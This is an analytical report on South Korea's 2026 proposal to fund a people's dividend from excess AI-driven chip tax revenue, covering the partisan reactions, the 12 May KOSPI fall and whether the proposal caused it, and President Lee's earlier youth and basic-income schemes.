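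Early on 14 May, Ellie Kim's *Presidential Office, Government Begin Review of Windfall Tax Allocation* (2026) cited government sources who said that Kim Yong-beom had recently told aides, including Ryu Deok-hyun, the secretary for fiscal planning, to study options for excess tax revenue. That afternoon the presidential office denied that anyone had ordered such a review but said the government discussed the economy and tax revenue continuously, according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue Is Not True* (2026). These discussions may not have differed much from a review. Less than two months later, the government and the Democratic Party agreed to create the Future Response Fund.

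### The charge of communism

Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, accused the government of wanting to take money companies had earned and redistribute it. "Isn't that something only the Communist Party does?" he asked, according to Asia Business Daily. Park Su-young called the proposal a "socialist rationing system" and warned that South Korea could go the way of Venezuela. Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Policy Chief's 'National Dividend' Proposal* reported that the party's floor leader, Song Eon-seok, blamed Kim for the fall in share prices and demanded his dismissal, and that the lawmaker Choi Eun-seok told Kim to resign.

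Ahn Do-geol, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's finance committee, replied on Facebook that nobody was going to force companies to share their profits. Ahn thought Kim wanted the government to agree on principles before a large amount of corporate tax arrived, so that it would not spend the money arbitrarily. Ahn thought critics who called the proposal communist were avoiding that subject.

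Ahn's argument was stronger. The government would collect the same tax from companies under the same law, with or without a people's dividend. Every government with a welfare state, including conservative ones, spends corporate tax on its citizens. Jang's description would fit a policy of seizing profits, but Kim had not proposed that in the post and had expressly ruled it out in his clarification.

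In a more serious argument, Park wrote that chip demand is cyclical and nobody knows when the boom will end. If the companies give their operating profits to unions and the public, he argued, they will have nothing left to invest. His point about investment has the same flaw as Jang's charge, because spending excess tax revenue would leave the companies with as much cash as before. But the chip cycle is a problem for Kim's proposal. Kim wanted a structural return to citizens based on a forecast that excess profits would last, and a pension increase or a rural basic income would still cost money after chip prices fell.

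Ahn's answer only partly addresses this. Agreeing on principles in advance could help if they included saving for bad years, but Kim had not said whether they would.

### Shareholders' rights

Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at KAIST, a leading science and technology university, argued in an interview that the proposal infringed the rights of shareholders and the market (Park Seo-young, *Lee Byung-tae: "People's Dividend Is the Product of a Feudal View of Companies"*, 2026). His criticism was awkward for the government because he was also vice chairman of the president's committee on deregulation. He thought the state was contradicting itself by pressing companies to improve their governance in the name of shareholders' rights while trying to decide how to use their profits for its own policies.

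The best reply is that shareholders own what is left after tax. If a company earns 100 won and pays 25 won in tax, its shareholders have a claim on the other 75 won, which they can receive as dividends or leave in the company to invest. A people's dividend would come out of the 25 won, so shareholders would have the same 75 won whether the government spent the tax on the dividend or on pensions, roads or debt repayment.

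This answers the objection to the proposal as Kim clarified it, but not the worry behind the objection. If half a century of shared effort entitles citizens to part of the gains, it is unclear why that part should be exactly what current tax rates produce. The Hankyoreh, a left-leaning daily, soon published an editorial that, according to a summary by Slow News, called for discussion of laws that would let the public share in excess profits through funds or additional taxes. A shareholder who read both the post and the editorial had some reason to fear higher taxes later, though parliament could have raised them before Kim's post too.

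Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, called the concept of excess profits dangerous and asked what standard would separate them from normal profits. This is a strong objection to a windfall tax but a weaker one to spending excess tax revenue, which the government can calculate without such a standard. Kim still needed some idea of excess profits for his prediction of a technology monopoly economy, but an error there would leave the government with less money than he hoped and would not cost companies anything.

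### Disagreement over how to spend the revenue

Some critics accepted that Kim was talking about tax revenue but disagreed with him about how to use it. Seo Kyung-ho, a columnist at the centre-right daily JoongAng Ilbo, thought a temporary surplus should pay for structural reforms, new sources of growth and debt repayment. The paper's editorial called the proposal careless, saying that the limits of redistribution need long deliberation. The left-wing Kyunghyang Shinmun said Kim had identified a real problem and that his idea for reducing inequality deserved public debate.

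This disagreement was more useful than the one about communism because the clarification could not resolve it. Money used to repay debt reduces future interest costs but can't also support rural incomes now. Kim had listed both as possible uses without ranking them, so Seo's position was closer to his than the tone of the argument suggested. President Lee had told his cabinet that it was irresponsible to keep demanding austerity and that the country needed active spending to raise growth, so his position differed from that of critics who wanted to repay debt first.

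The Democratic Party defended Kim without committing itself to the idea. Kang Jun-hyun, its chief spokesperson, said on 14 May that Kim had shared a personal view about reallocating excess tax revenue, and called the talk of socialism absurd, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense That Semiconductor Dividends Would Send KOSPI Tumbling"* (2026). Jung Cheong-rae, then the party leader, said there had been no discussion with the government. He wanted academics to study the idea first and the party to build public consensus before writing any law.

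Han Jeoung-ae, who chaired the party's policy committee, gave a different argument for the dividend. She argued that as AI raises output and reduces the number of jobs, someone must still be able to buy the goods. This would justify regular payments to people whose wages fall. Kim's argument was based on unusually high chip profits, which can arise without job losses, so the two arguments could justify payments at different times and to different people.

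Kim returned to the subject on 24 June at a forum of the Kwanhun Club, a journalists' association. He called for a public discussion of how to use excess tax revenue and said the country had to balance investment, saving and welfare, Moon Jang-won reported in *Kim Yong-beom: "The Country Gets Richer, but Some People Drift Away from Growth"* (2026). He spoke of "K-shaped growth", in which one part of the population rises with the economy while another falls behind. His remarks introduced the proposal more clearly than the May essay because they began with tax revenue and named the competing uses.

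By then the government was considering both a future response fund and a sovereign wealth fund. The next day, the business paper Edaily reported a more specific suggestion in *"Turn Excess Chip Tax Revenue into a Fund and Pay a People's Dividend"* (2026). The state would put the excess revenue into a sovereign wealth fund designed to pay dividends to citizens. This would address much of Park's concern about the chip cycle, since a fund can keep earning returns after tax revenue falls. But the first payments would be small. If the government invested 50 trillion won and paid out 4 percent a year, each of South Korea's roughly 51 million people would receive about 39,000 won.

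### The local elections and public opinion

South Koreans voted in local elections on 3 June, 23 days after the post. Jang made his remark about communism at the launch of his party's election committee in North Gyeongsang province. Han Dong-hoon was running as an independent in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, and Choi Eun-seok had also announced plans to run for office. A Democratic Party official told Asia Business Daily that posts by senior aides can bring long-term issues into public debate early, but that at a sensitive time people may treat a single word as a policy signal.

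The campaign gave both sides reasons to avoid the details. The opposition gained more from a simple charge of seizing profits than from a debate about the order of payments in the National Finance Act. The ruling party could leave the matter to academics and avoid promising money or rejecting the idea before the vote. The speakers may still have been sincere, and several repeated positions they had long held.

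Polls offer only indirect evidence of what the public thought of the proposal. In late June, Son Ga-young's *Over 60 Percent of Citizens Agree on Sharing Excess Chip Profits with Subcontractors and Creating a Common-Wealth Fund* (2026) reported majority support for two related ideas. Sharing profits with subcontractors would take money from the chipmakers, which Kim had said he did not want to do. A common-wealth fund is closer to his proposal, but someone could support it without wanting the government to spend tax revenue on start-ups or artists. The result suggests that sharing the gains was popular in principle, but it cannot show whether people preferred a people's dividend to lower debt, because neither idea in the headline involved that choice.

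An earlier survey by the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research institute, found that 56.8 percent of respondents wanted higher taxes on people with high incomes. Respondents in every income bracket most often said high earners should pay for welfare, according to *More than half of S Koreans want wealthy to pay more tax* (Lim, 2026), published in March. Lim's report concerned taxes on people, and companies' profits raise different questions, partly because millions of South Koreans own shares.

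In *"Fewer Jobs" vs "Less Polarisation"* (2026), Na Byung-ju found that people in their twenties and thirties were still arguing about AI companies' profits five weeks after Kim's clarification. Some feared that sharing the excess profits would discourage investment and leave fewer jobs for their generation, while others hoped it would reduce inequality.

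## The stock market fall of 12 May 2026

Share prices in Seoul were already falling on 12 May when Kim Yong-beom explained that he had meant excess tax revenue. That morning the KOSPI had come within a point of 8,000 for the first time. It then fell to 5.1 percent below the previous day's close, but recovered a little over half of that loss by the end of trading. Bloomberg attributed the swing to Kim's post, while Korean brokers mostly gave other reasons. The opposition used the fall to demand Kim's dismissal.

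### The day by the clock

On Monday 11 May, the day before the fall, the KOSPI rose 4.32 percent to a record close, with SK hynix up 11.51 percent and Samsung up 6.33 percent, according to Financial News' *How High Will It Go?* (2026). Kim published his essay late that night, hours after trading ended.

| Seoul time | Event | KOSPI | Change from Monday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, close | Record close | 7,822.24 | |
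| Around midnight | Kim's post | | |
| Tuesday, 9:00 a.m. | Open | 7,953.41 | +1.7% |
| Early trading | High of the day | 7,999.67 | +2.3% |
| 9:55 a.m. | Index still up | 7,922.08 | +1.3% |
| About 10 a.m. | Heavy selling starts | | |
| Before 1:30 p.m. | Low of the day | 7,421.71 | −5.1% |
| 1:30 p.m. | Most of the rebound over | 7,632.12 | −2.4% |
| 3:30 p.m. | Close | 7,643.15 | −2.3% |

Samsung and SK hynix shares hit record highs in early trading, at 291,500 and 1,967,000 won. DigitalToday reported that they closed at 279,000 and 1,835,000 won. Asia Business Daily misprinted Samsung's high as 2,915,000 won.

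The table lacks the two most important times, when Bloomberg first reported the post and when Kim clarified it. The market reports in the Korean press give neither. Bloomberg Law's copy of the story shows 4:16 p.m. UTC (1:16 a.m. on Wednesday in Seoul), but that is the time of a second update. Bloomberg placed the clarification between the low and the rebound. If that is right, Kim must have spoken before 1:30 p.m., because *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630* (Lim, 2026) shows that the index had made nearly all of its recovery by then.

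The KOSPI plunged about ten hours after Kim's post, but some accounts make the link to him look closer than it was. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* put the plunge at around 10 a.m., "immediately after" he posted.

### The $300 billion figure

Many news reports said the episode had wiped out $300 billion, but they disagreed about which stocks that figure covered. *SanDisk, Micron Stocks Plummet As Korea Shockwave Batters The Great Memory Boom* (2026), an article on the online broker Webull's site, gave it as the KOSPI's loss during the index's 5.1 percent fall. The Indian broadcaster NDTV gave almost the same figure for chip stocks worldwide.

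The KOSPI version is easy to check. KOSPI companies were worth a total of 6,410.9 trillion won at Monday's close, and a dollar cost about 1,490 won on Tuesday. If market value moved in proportion to the index, the losses were as follows.

| Period | Fall in points | Trillion won | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's close to Tuesday's low | 400.53 | 328 | 220 |
| Tuesday's high to Tuesday's low | 577.96 | 474 | 318 |
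| Monday's close to Tuesday's close | 179.09 | 147 | 99 |

The figure of $300 billion is about right for the 7.2 percent drop from the day's high to its low. It is too high for the 5.1 percent fall that reports usually linked it to, and three times what shareholders had lost by the close. *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026) reports that the KOSPI did lose about that much from the previous day's close to the close on 15 October, when it fell 7.57 percent, or nearly 400 trillion won ($297.7 billion).

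### Who sold, and which shares fell

Foreign investors sold a net 5.6 trillion won of KOSPI shares on 12 May, and Korean institutions sold a net 1.2 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026). Individual South Koreans bought a net 6.7 trillion won.

The foreign selling had started well before the post. Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index Rebounds to a Record High, Closes at 7,490* (2026) reported that foreigners sold more than 7 trillion won net on 7 May, and the index rose that day anyway because South Koreans bought so much. Over the four trading days to 12 May they sold about 19.3 trillion won, according to Seo (2026), in *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999*. (The English text prints 1.9 trillion, which cannot be right when 7 May alone came to more than 7 trillion. Several of Financial News' English market reports have the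 same tenfold error.)

Financial News' *KOSPI Holds in the 7,900 Range Ahead of 8,000* (2026) reported that foreigners had already sold a net 2.0 trillion won by 9:55 a.m. on 12 May, while the index was still up. By 1:30 p.m. the total was 5.0 trillion. Net sales averaged roughly 36 billion won a minute before 9:55 and 14 billion a minute afterwards. Trading is always busiest at the open, and there could have been a burst of selling at 10 a.m., since the second figure is an average over three and a half hours. Still, more than a third of the day's foreign selling came before the index turned down.

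The pattern across companies is also informative, because a tax on chip profits would not hurt every company equally.

| | 9:55 a.m. | 1:30 p.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | +1.28% | −2.43% | −2.29% |
| Samsung Electronics | +0.18% | −3.68% | −2.28% |
| SK hynix | +2.71% | −0.69% | −2.39% |
| Hyundai Motor | +5.26% | −1.55% | 0% |
| Brokerages | −1.70% | −6.96% | −6.25% |
| Construction | −1.99% | −5.56% | −5.00% |
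| Telecommunications | +5.20% | +2.32% | +3.64% |

Over the whole day, Samsung and SK hynix fell about as much as the index, while brokerages and builders fell more than twice as much. From 9:55 a.m. to the close, SK hynix and the carmaker Hyundai Motor each lost about 5 percent, while Samsung lost 2.5 percent, less than the index. Across the KOSPI, 733 stocks fell and 146 rose. If investors had mainly feared a levy on chip profits, the two chipmakers should have done worse than companies that would not have to pay it.

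Foreigners bought a net 510 billion won of shares that day on the KOSDAQ, South Korea's market for smaller companies, and were small net buyers of KOSPI futures. They would probably have sold those too if a more general fear about the government's economic policy had caused the broad fall.

### What analysts and fund managers said

Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities had given reasons for caution in the morning report that showed the index still rising. The KOSPI had jumped 18.5 percent in five trading days, US inflation figures for April were about to come out, and US-Iran talks were uncertain. Han thought the size of the rally was itself becoming a burden. These reasons are better evidence than most of the commentary because Han gave them before the market fell.

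After the close, Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, mentioned the stalled talks with Iran and a surge in long-term bond yields in the United States and Japan. Higher yields make shares less attractive because investors can earn more from bonds. Yang also thought foreign investors were keener to take profits after such a sharp rise in share prices. Seo reported that other brokers pointed to rebalancing. For example, a fund that aims to keep 20 percent of its money in South Korean chipmakers has to sell some shares when a rally takes them to 25 percent, regardless of its managers' opinion of the government.

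In Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026), Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan Investment & Securities described a sudden wave of selling after 10 a.m., followed by bargain hunting once prices had dropped. By his account, bargain hunting could explain the rebound without a clarification from Kim.

Others blamed the post. Some investors took the proposal as a sign of additional taxes on chip companies, according to Bloomberg, as summarised in Kang's *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by 'AI Citizen Dividend' Remarks*. NDTV reported that Peter Sidorov, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, also connected the drop to the "citizen dividend". Oninvest's *Seoul has proposed sharing AI earnings with citizens* retold a Financial Times article in which two people in Seoul explained the worry in more detail. Chaewon Lee, chairman of Life Asset Management, thought Kim had first proposed redistributing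 both excess corporate profits and extra tax revenue, and wanted clearer signals about how the plan would work. Namuh Rhee, who chairs the Korean Corporate Governance Forum, said investors took the remarks as a hint of anti-market policy and worried that the government might retreat from its reforms of the stock market and of company boards.

Rhee's version fits the broad fall in prices better than a chip levy does, since governance reform matters to shareholders of nearly every company, but it fits the foreign purchases on the KOSDAQ less well.

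Samsung's largest union was also due to start an 18-day strike on 21 May, and government-mediated bonus talks had run for 11 hours on Monday without agreement before resuming on Tuesday, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean official proposes 'citizen dividend' payouts from AI windfall*. The strike threat might explain some of the weakness in Samsung's shares, but it would hardly explain a fall in construction shares.

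### What investors had to price

A share's price depends on the profit investors expect the company to earn after tax. The imaginary chipmaker used earlier to define the tax terms has 300 billion won left after ordinary tax. Paying a people's dividend out of that tax would not change this amount, so the shares should keep their value.

A new levy is different. A 20 percent windfall tax on the chipmaker's 240 billion won of excess profit would cost it 48 billion a year and leave shareholders with 252 billion, or 16 percent less. If investors were certain of the levy and expected every future year to look like this one, the shares should fall by about 16 percent. If they thought there was one chance in four, the fall should be about 4 percent:

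fall in share value ≈ probability of the levy × share of future after-tax profit it would take

A 5 percent fall could therefore mean that investors think a mild levy is likely, or that they think a harsh one is possible but unlikely.

| Share of future after-tax profit taken | Probability that gives a 5% fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 16% (the levy in the example) | 31% |
| 25% | 20% |
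| 50% | 10% |

These figures assume a permanent levy, but a windfall tax usually lasts only as long as the windfall. If the levy applied for two years, and profits from those years accounted for 30 percent of the shares' value, it would take 16 percent of that 30 percent, or just under 5 percent of the total. Even a 5 percent fall would then be justified only if investors were certain the levy would be introduced.

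The KOSPI's fall is even harder to explain this way, because most of its companies don't make chips. Samsung and SK hynix make up about half of the index, so a levy on them alone could lower it by 5 percent only if both shares fell by about 10 percent. In the example, investors would have to think a levy more than 60 percent likely for that to happen. Kim's post didn't specify a tax, rate or date, and the National Assembly would have had to approve any levy, so it is hard to believe that many investors thought a levy was that likely.

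Fear of the levy in the example would explain the chipmakers' entire 2.3 percent loss at the close if investors saw a 14 percent chance of it being imposed. That probability isn't absurd for a day on which the president's policy chief had written about returning excess profits to citizens. But the rest of the market fell by as much with no such levy to fear, so the calculation shows only that the chipmakers' loss wasn't too large for fear of the levy to explain.

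Investors who understood Kim correctly could also have had a reason to sell. If the government used boom revenue to start payments it could not easily stop, it might need to raise taxes when chip profits fell. The expected cost to shareholders would be smaller and further off than that of an immediate levy. None of the analysts who commented that day mentioned this risk.

### What an event study would need

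Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They establish when investors learned the news and choose a short period around that time. Then they estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with a comparable share or index. The difference between the actual and predicted change is the abnormal return. They compare it with abnormal returns on ordinary days to see whether it is unusually large.

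The KOSPI fell 6.3 percent between 9:55 a.m. and its low. Suppose that Japanese chip shares fell 2 percent over the same period, and that in earlier months the KOSPI had typically moved 1.5 percent for each 1 percent move in those shares. The predicted fall would be 3 percent, leaving an abnormal return of −3.3 percent. If gaps that large occurred on one morning in five that spring, this one would be weak evidence for any particular cause.

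The hardest thing to establish about 12 May is whether the post set off the fall. The post was public from around midnight, and critics of Bloomberg's account stress that the market opened higher nine hours later. This argument works well for South Korean investors, who could read the post at once, but less well for foreign investors, many of whom would have depended on an English-language report. razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%* says that word of the post began to spread at around 10 a.m., but razomua.media is a small outlet far from Seoul. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the time of Bloomberg's first story could nearly settle the question. If the slide began even five minutes before the story, the story did not start it. The same test would work for the clarification and the rebound.

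A good comparison is also hard to find. American exchanges are closed during Seoul's trading hours. Taipei's exchange opened at 10 a.m. Seoul time, just as the selling started, so there are no prices for Taiwanese chip shares from the minutes before. Japanese chip shares would be a better comparison because Tokyo's trading hours are nearly the same as Seoul's. But a fall in Samsung's price could have pulled them down too, which would make the effect of the post look smaller than it was.

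By 1 p.m. later that day in New York, Micron had fallen 10.3 percent, Intel 11 percent and Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, 14.9 percent, according to Webull. Samsung and SK hynix, the companies that a South Korean levy would hit, had fallen far less. If anything, a tax on these two companies should help Micron, their main rival. Webull attributed the American losses to fears that other governments would copy Kim's reasoning. Investors may have had that fear, but a simpler explanation is that chip shares everywhere had risen very fast and many holders were ready to sell. A fund of memory-chip shares launched in April had gained more than 90 percent in little over a month.

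Kim's post probably added to the selling after 10 a.m., since fund managers said it worried investors and the reports of a possible tax gave foreigners a reason to sell faster. But it is unlikely to have caused most of the fall, because foreigners were already selling heavily and the chipmakers did no worse than the rest of the market. The 2.3 percent loss was also small beside the previous day's gain, and SK hynix still closed almost 9 percent higher than on the previous Friday.

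### Bloomberg's correction

On 14 May the presidential office wrote to Bloomberg to demand a correction and an apology. It said that Kim had never advocated redistributing corporate profits and that Bloomberg's "inaccurate framing has caused market confusion", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"*. It also objected to the suggestion that Kim had later changed his position.

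The letter does not fit well with the Democratic Party's position. On the same day, the party's chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, called it "utterly absurd" to claim that the proposal had made the KOSPI plunge, Financial News reported. If Bloomberg's description of the proposal hurt investor sentiment, investors were reacting to the proposal as they understood it. Song Eon-seok, the opposition's floor leader, said that the market had reacted immediately, but share prices rose for the first hour of trading.

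Bloomberg then issued a correction, which President Lee praised on 21 May as an example to South Korean media. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*, the correction made clear that Kim had proposed using excess tax revenue generated by AI profits. It does not explain why share prices fell.

### The following weeks and the remarks of 24 June

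The KOSPI opened lower again on 13 May. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Falls Early in the Session... Drops 2% to the 7,400 Level* (2026) attributed the fall to weak American chip shares. The index closed at 7,981.41 on 14 May, 2 percent above its level before the post. Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index Plunges More Than 6% After Hitting 8,000* (2026) reported that it passed 8,000 during trading the next day and then fell 6.12 percent, far more than on 12 May. It first closed above 8,000 on 26 May, according to DigitalToday.

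The quick recovery suggests that the post did no large lasting damage to share prices. Investors may still have reacted to the post at first, then been reassured when Kim and Lee both denied that anyone was proposing to distribute corporate profits. The index was moving by 4 or 6 percent in a day, so a lasting effect of 1 percent would be impossible to detect.

A Facebook post by Kim on Saturday 20 June provides a rough second test of whether his remarks moved the market. He wrote that the boom was real and that the country needed imagination to channel corporate profits and public money towards vulnerable groups and future industries, according to Park Yerim's *South Korea Experiencing 'Historic Boom'* (2026), on the website SBS Star. This wording was at least as easy to misread as his wording in May. The KOSPI closed at 9,114.55 on the next trading day, then lost a record 910.71 points,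 or 9.99 percent, on 23 June. Financial News' *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling* (2026) attributed the fall to weak American technology shares, doubts about the profitability of AI and the index provider MSCI's decision to leave South Korea off its watchlist for developed-market status.

Kim told the Kwanhun Club forum the next day that AI could make a country rich but could not guarantee that everyone would share equally in the gains. *Reaffirming Shared Benefits* (2026), a note on the Chinese financial site JRJ, reported that some analysts attributed a sudden dive in South Korean shares during the session to his remarks, but it named no analysts and gave no figures. The KOSPI still ended 24 June some 3 percent higher, at about 8,471. This close is calculated from Financial News' *KOSPI Nears Reclaiming the 9,000 Level* (2026), which reported that the index gained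 5.47 percent on 25 June to close at 8,934.29. A brief dip the day after a record fall needs no special cause, and the case for blaming Kim is much weaker for this dip than for the fall in May.

The longest decline came after Kim left office on 1 September. Investors sold AI shares around the world that autumn because they doubted companies could keep up their spending on data centres. On 23 November the KOSPI closed at 4,708.54, its lowest since 13 January (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*).

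## President Lee's earlier basic-income schemes

Ten years before Kim Yong-beom proposed the people's dividend, Lee Jae Myung was mayor of Seongnam, a city of about a million people near Seoul, and was paying 24-year-olds what he called a dividend. He later proposed or paid several other benefits as governor, presidential candidate and president.

| Scheme | Recipients | Amount per person | Form | Source of money |
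|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seongnam Youth Dividend, from 2016 | All 24-year-olds in the city | 1 million won over one year | Local gift vouchers | City budget |
| Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income, from April 2019 | 24-year-olds with long enough residence in the province | 1 million won over one year | Local currency | Province and cities |
| Basic-income plan of 2021 (never paid) | Everyone | 500,000 won a year | Not settled | Taxes on land, carbon and digital services |
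| Consumption coupons, 2025 | Everyone, then all but the top 10% by income | 150,000–450,000 won, then 100,000 won | Coupons for smaller businesses | Supplementary budget |
| Rural basic-income pilot, 2026–2027 | Residents of selected counties | 150,000 won a month | Local vouchers | National and local budgets |

### The youth payments in Seongnam and Gyeonggi

Lee chose 24-year-olds because many South Koreans finish university and look for their first real job at about that age. Seongnam paid them 250,000 won a quarter in vouchers that could be spent at markets, restaurants and small shops but not at supermarket chains. Chon (2020), in *Essays on Labor and Development Economics*, describes how the central government tried to stop the scheme. President Park Geun-hye rebuked local governments for promising welfare benefits in November 2015, and the welfare ministry declared the payment unacceptable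 a month later. Seongnam took the dispute to the Constitutional Court and started paying in January 2016 without waiting for a ruling. For most of that year the city paid only half of each instalment, and it paid the balance at the end of the year. It dropped the case in May 2017, after Moon Jae-in became president.

Lee became governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, in 2018 and extended the payment to the whole province the next year. The Stanford Social Innovation Review put the number of 24-year-olds there at 175,000, so the full cost would be about 175 billion won a year. The scheme continued after Lee left the governorship, and in June 2026 the province was still taking applications from 24-year-olds who had lived there for three consecutive years or ten in total, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Province Accepting Applications for "Youth Basic Income"*. But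 cities can opt out, and Seongnam itself had done so by 2024, according to the same newspaper's *A 24-Year-Old Youth Living in Seongnam and Uijeongbu Will Not Receive*.

Chon's study of Seongnam, the most careful evaluation of these payments, tests whether the money made young people work less. Seongnam is richer than most of Gyeonggi, so comparing it with the average city there would be misleading. Chon instead used the synthetic control method, which combines other cities into an artificial Seongnam that matches the real one as closely as possible before the payments began. For employment, the best match was 44 percent Anyang, 29 percent Goyang, 22 percent Yongin and 5 percent Pyeongtaek. Any gap that opened between the real and artificial cities after January 2016 is the estimated effect of the payment. Chon then repeated the analysis for each of the comparison cities, which had paid nothing,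 to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

| Outcome for 24-year-olds, 2016–2018 | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval, from a follow-up regression |
|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +0.5 points | −7.3 to +8.2 points |
| Share working or looking for work | +3.8 points | −1.2 to +7.8 points |
| Hours worked per week | −1.6 | −3.7 to +0.7 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Chon writes in the abstract that the payment had no effect on work, but in the conclusion that there is no evidence of a large effect. The second wording is better, because the data are compatible with both a seven-point fall in employment and an eight-point rise.

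*A Study on the Labour Market Outcomes of Seongnam's Youth Dividend*, a Korean journal article, found more favourable results. It compared 25-year-olds in Seongnam with those in Gwacheon, Hanam and Yongin and found mostly positive effects, more on the quality of jobs than on their number. Chon's method gave Gwacheon and Hanam no weight in matching Seongnam's employment, so they may be poor comparisons.

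Even a precise estimate from Seongnam would be weak evidence of how a permanent national dividend would affect work. The payment came to about 83,000 won a month and stopped after a year, so recipients had little reason to turn down a job because of it. A payment for life might change more decisions, and the taxes needed to fund it could also affect work.

The official evaluation of the Gyeonggi scheme covers more outcomes but is harder to rely on. The Gyeonggi Research Institute surveyed 11,335 recipients before and after the payments, along with 800 young people elsewhere in the country. It then subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first (difference-in-differences). Yamamori (2021), in *Results from the Youth Basic Income in South Korea*, reports improvements in happiness, mental health, diet, exercise and economic activity, but not how large they were. The small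 comparison group limits precision. On a yes-or-no question, its 800 answers alone give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, however many recipients reply. The institute is also affiliated with the province that ran the scheme.

The institute also interviewed 42 people, who were less enthusiastic than the survey results might suggest. *The Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income* (2021), a summary on the Basic Income Earth Network's website, reports that recipients found the amount too small to call "basic" and the payments too short-lived to plan around, but liked spending the money in their own neighbourhoods.

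BIEN also passed on a finding that small businesses' sales rose by 45 percent. The payment was too small to have caused this across the province. The 175 billion won comes to less than 15,000 won for each of Gyeonggi's roughly 12 million residents. That would raise small businesses' sales by 45 percent only if the average resident normally spent about 32,000 won a year at them. The figure may cover only a narrow group of shops, or the rise may have had other causes.

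### From a national pledge to a "basic society"

In 2021, as a leading candidate for the 2022 presidential election, Lee proposed paying every South Korean 500,000 won a year. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he planned to start with less and raise the amount as he increased taxes on land, carbon emissions and digital services. The full payment would have cost about 25.5 trillion won a year, nearly 150 times as much as the Gyeonggi scheme. In July 2021 he promised to double the payment to 1 million won a year by the end of his term. He narrowly lost the election to Yoon Suk Yeol.

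By 2025 Lee was talking instead about a "basic society", in which the community guarantees the essentials of everyone's life. This could mean cash or services, and he named no sum. He explained the idea in a conversation with AI experts that his party's research institute released on YouTube on 2 March 2025. (The English version of The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"* gives the month as June, by which time Lee no longer led the party.) He wanted every citizen to be able to use generative AI for free, and imagined people sharing the income from solar and wind power. He admitted that a basic society needs money and said he believed AI would make it possible.

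Lee changed how he proposed to pay for his ideas as well as what he promised. The 2021 plan relied on new taxes. In 2025 he hoped the public could own part of the new wealth from the start.

### Owning 30 percent of a Korean Nvidia

In the same conversation, Lee gave the example of a future company like Nvidia, the American maker of AI processors. If the people held 30 percent of its shares, he said, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. He suggested that the state or a national fund could invest in AI and hold the stake.

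The imaginary chipmaker from the background section shows how this differs from spending tax revenue. Suppose the state owns 30 percent of the company, which pays out a fifth of its after-tax profit as dividends and keeps the rest. All figures are in billion won.

| | Boom year | Poor year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 400 | 40 |
| Tax at 25% | 100 | 10 |
| Profit after tax | 300 | 30 |
| State's share of dividends | 18 | 1.8 |
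| State's share of retained profit | 72 | 7.2 |

The state collects the tax whether or not it owns shares. The stake adds 18 billion won in cash in the boom year, much less than the tax. It also gives the state a claim on another 72 billion won, but that money stays in the company. To spend it, the state would have to wait for larger dividends or sell shares, which would reduce its stake.

Ownership also exposes the state to losses that taxation does not. When a company loses money, the state collects little or no tax from it that year, but if the state is also a shareholder, the value of its stake falls too. In return, the state would get votes at shareholders' meetings, which it doesn't get by taxing the company.

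The public would also have to acquire the shares. If the chipmaker's shares cost ten times its annual after-tax profit, a 30 percent stake costs 900 billion won, and the state gains only if the company does better than other investors expected. Investing early, as Lee seemed to have in mind, is cheaper but riskier. A fund that puts the same amount into each of 100 start-ups and loses everything on 99 of them needs a hundredfold return on the last one to break even. The state could also force a company to hand over shares, but that would take 30 percent of the company from its owners, which is far harsher than the windfall tax that investors feared in May 2026.

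Lee was talking about a company that did not exist yet, so his remark gives the public no claim on Samsung or SK hynix. Kim's proposal did not require shares, because the two companies already owed the tax.

### The 2025 consumption coupons

Lee's first large payment as president was a stimulus for a weak economy. From July 2025 the government gave everyone "livelihood recovery consumption coupons" worth 150,000 to 450,000 won, with more for people on low incomes. A second round gave 100,000 won to all but the richest tenth. People could spend the coupons only at smaller businesses and within a set period. The coupons cost 13.52 trillion won, about 265,000 won per resident, which the government funded through a supplementary budget months before the chip windfall. Because they were a one-off and the amount depended on income, they were not a basic income.

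The data on the coupons are better than those on the youth payments. Jang Woo-hyun and a team at the Korea Institute of Public Finance, working for the interior ministry, used records from six card companies that handle about three-quarters of the country's card payments. They found that each won of coupons raised small businesses' sales by 0.433 won, for a total increase of 5.86 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Small Business Sales Increase by 430,000 Won per 1 Million Won*. The rest of the coupon money went to purchases people would have made at those businesses anyway.

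Ha Jeong-seok and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea writing in their own names, arrived at about half that. The Asia Business Daily reported their estimate that a 100,000 won coupon led to about 20,000 won of extra spending, and that the effect lasted one or two months. In total, the coupons produced 2.8 trillion won in additional sales and added 0.12 percent to GDP. (The Korea Times' *Gov't cash handouts estimated to have created $8.9 bil. in additional sales* (2026) has this wrong in its headline, where $8.9 billion is the cost of the coupons.)

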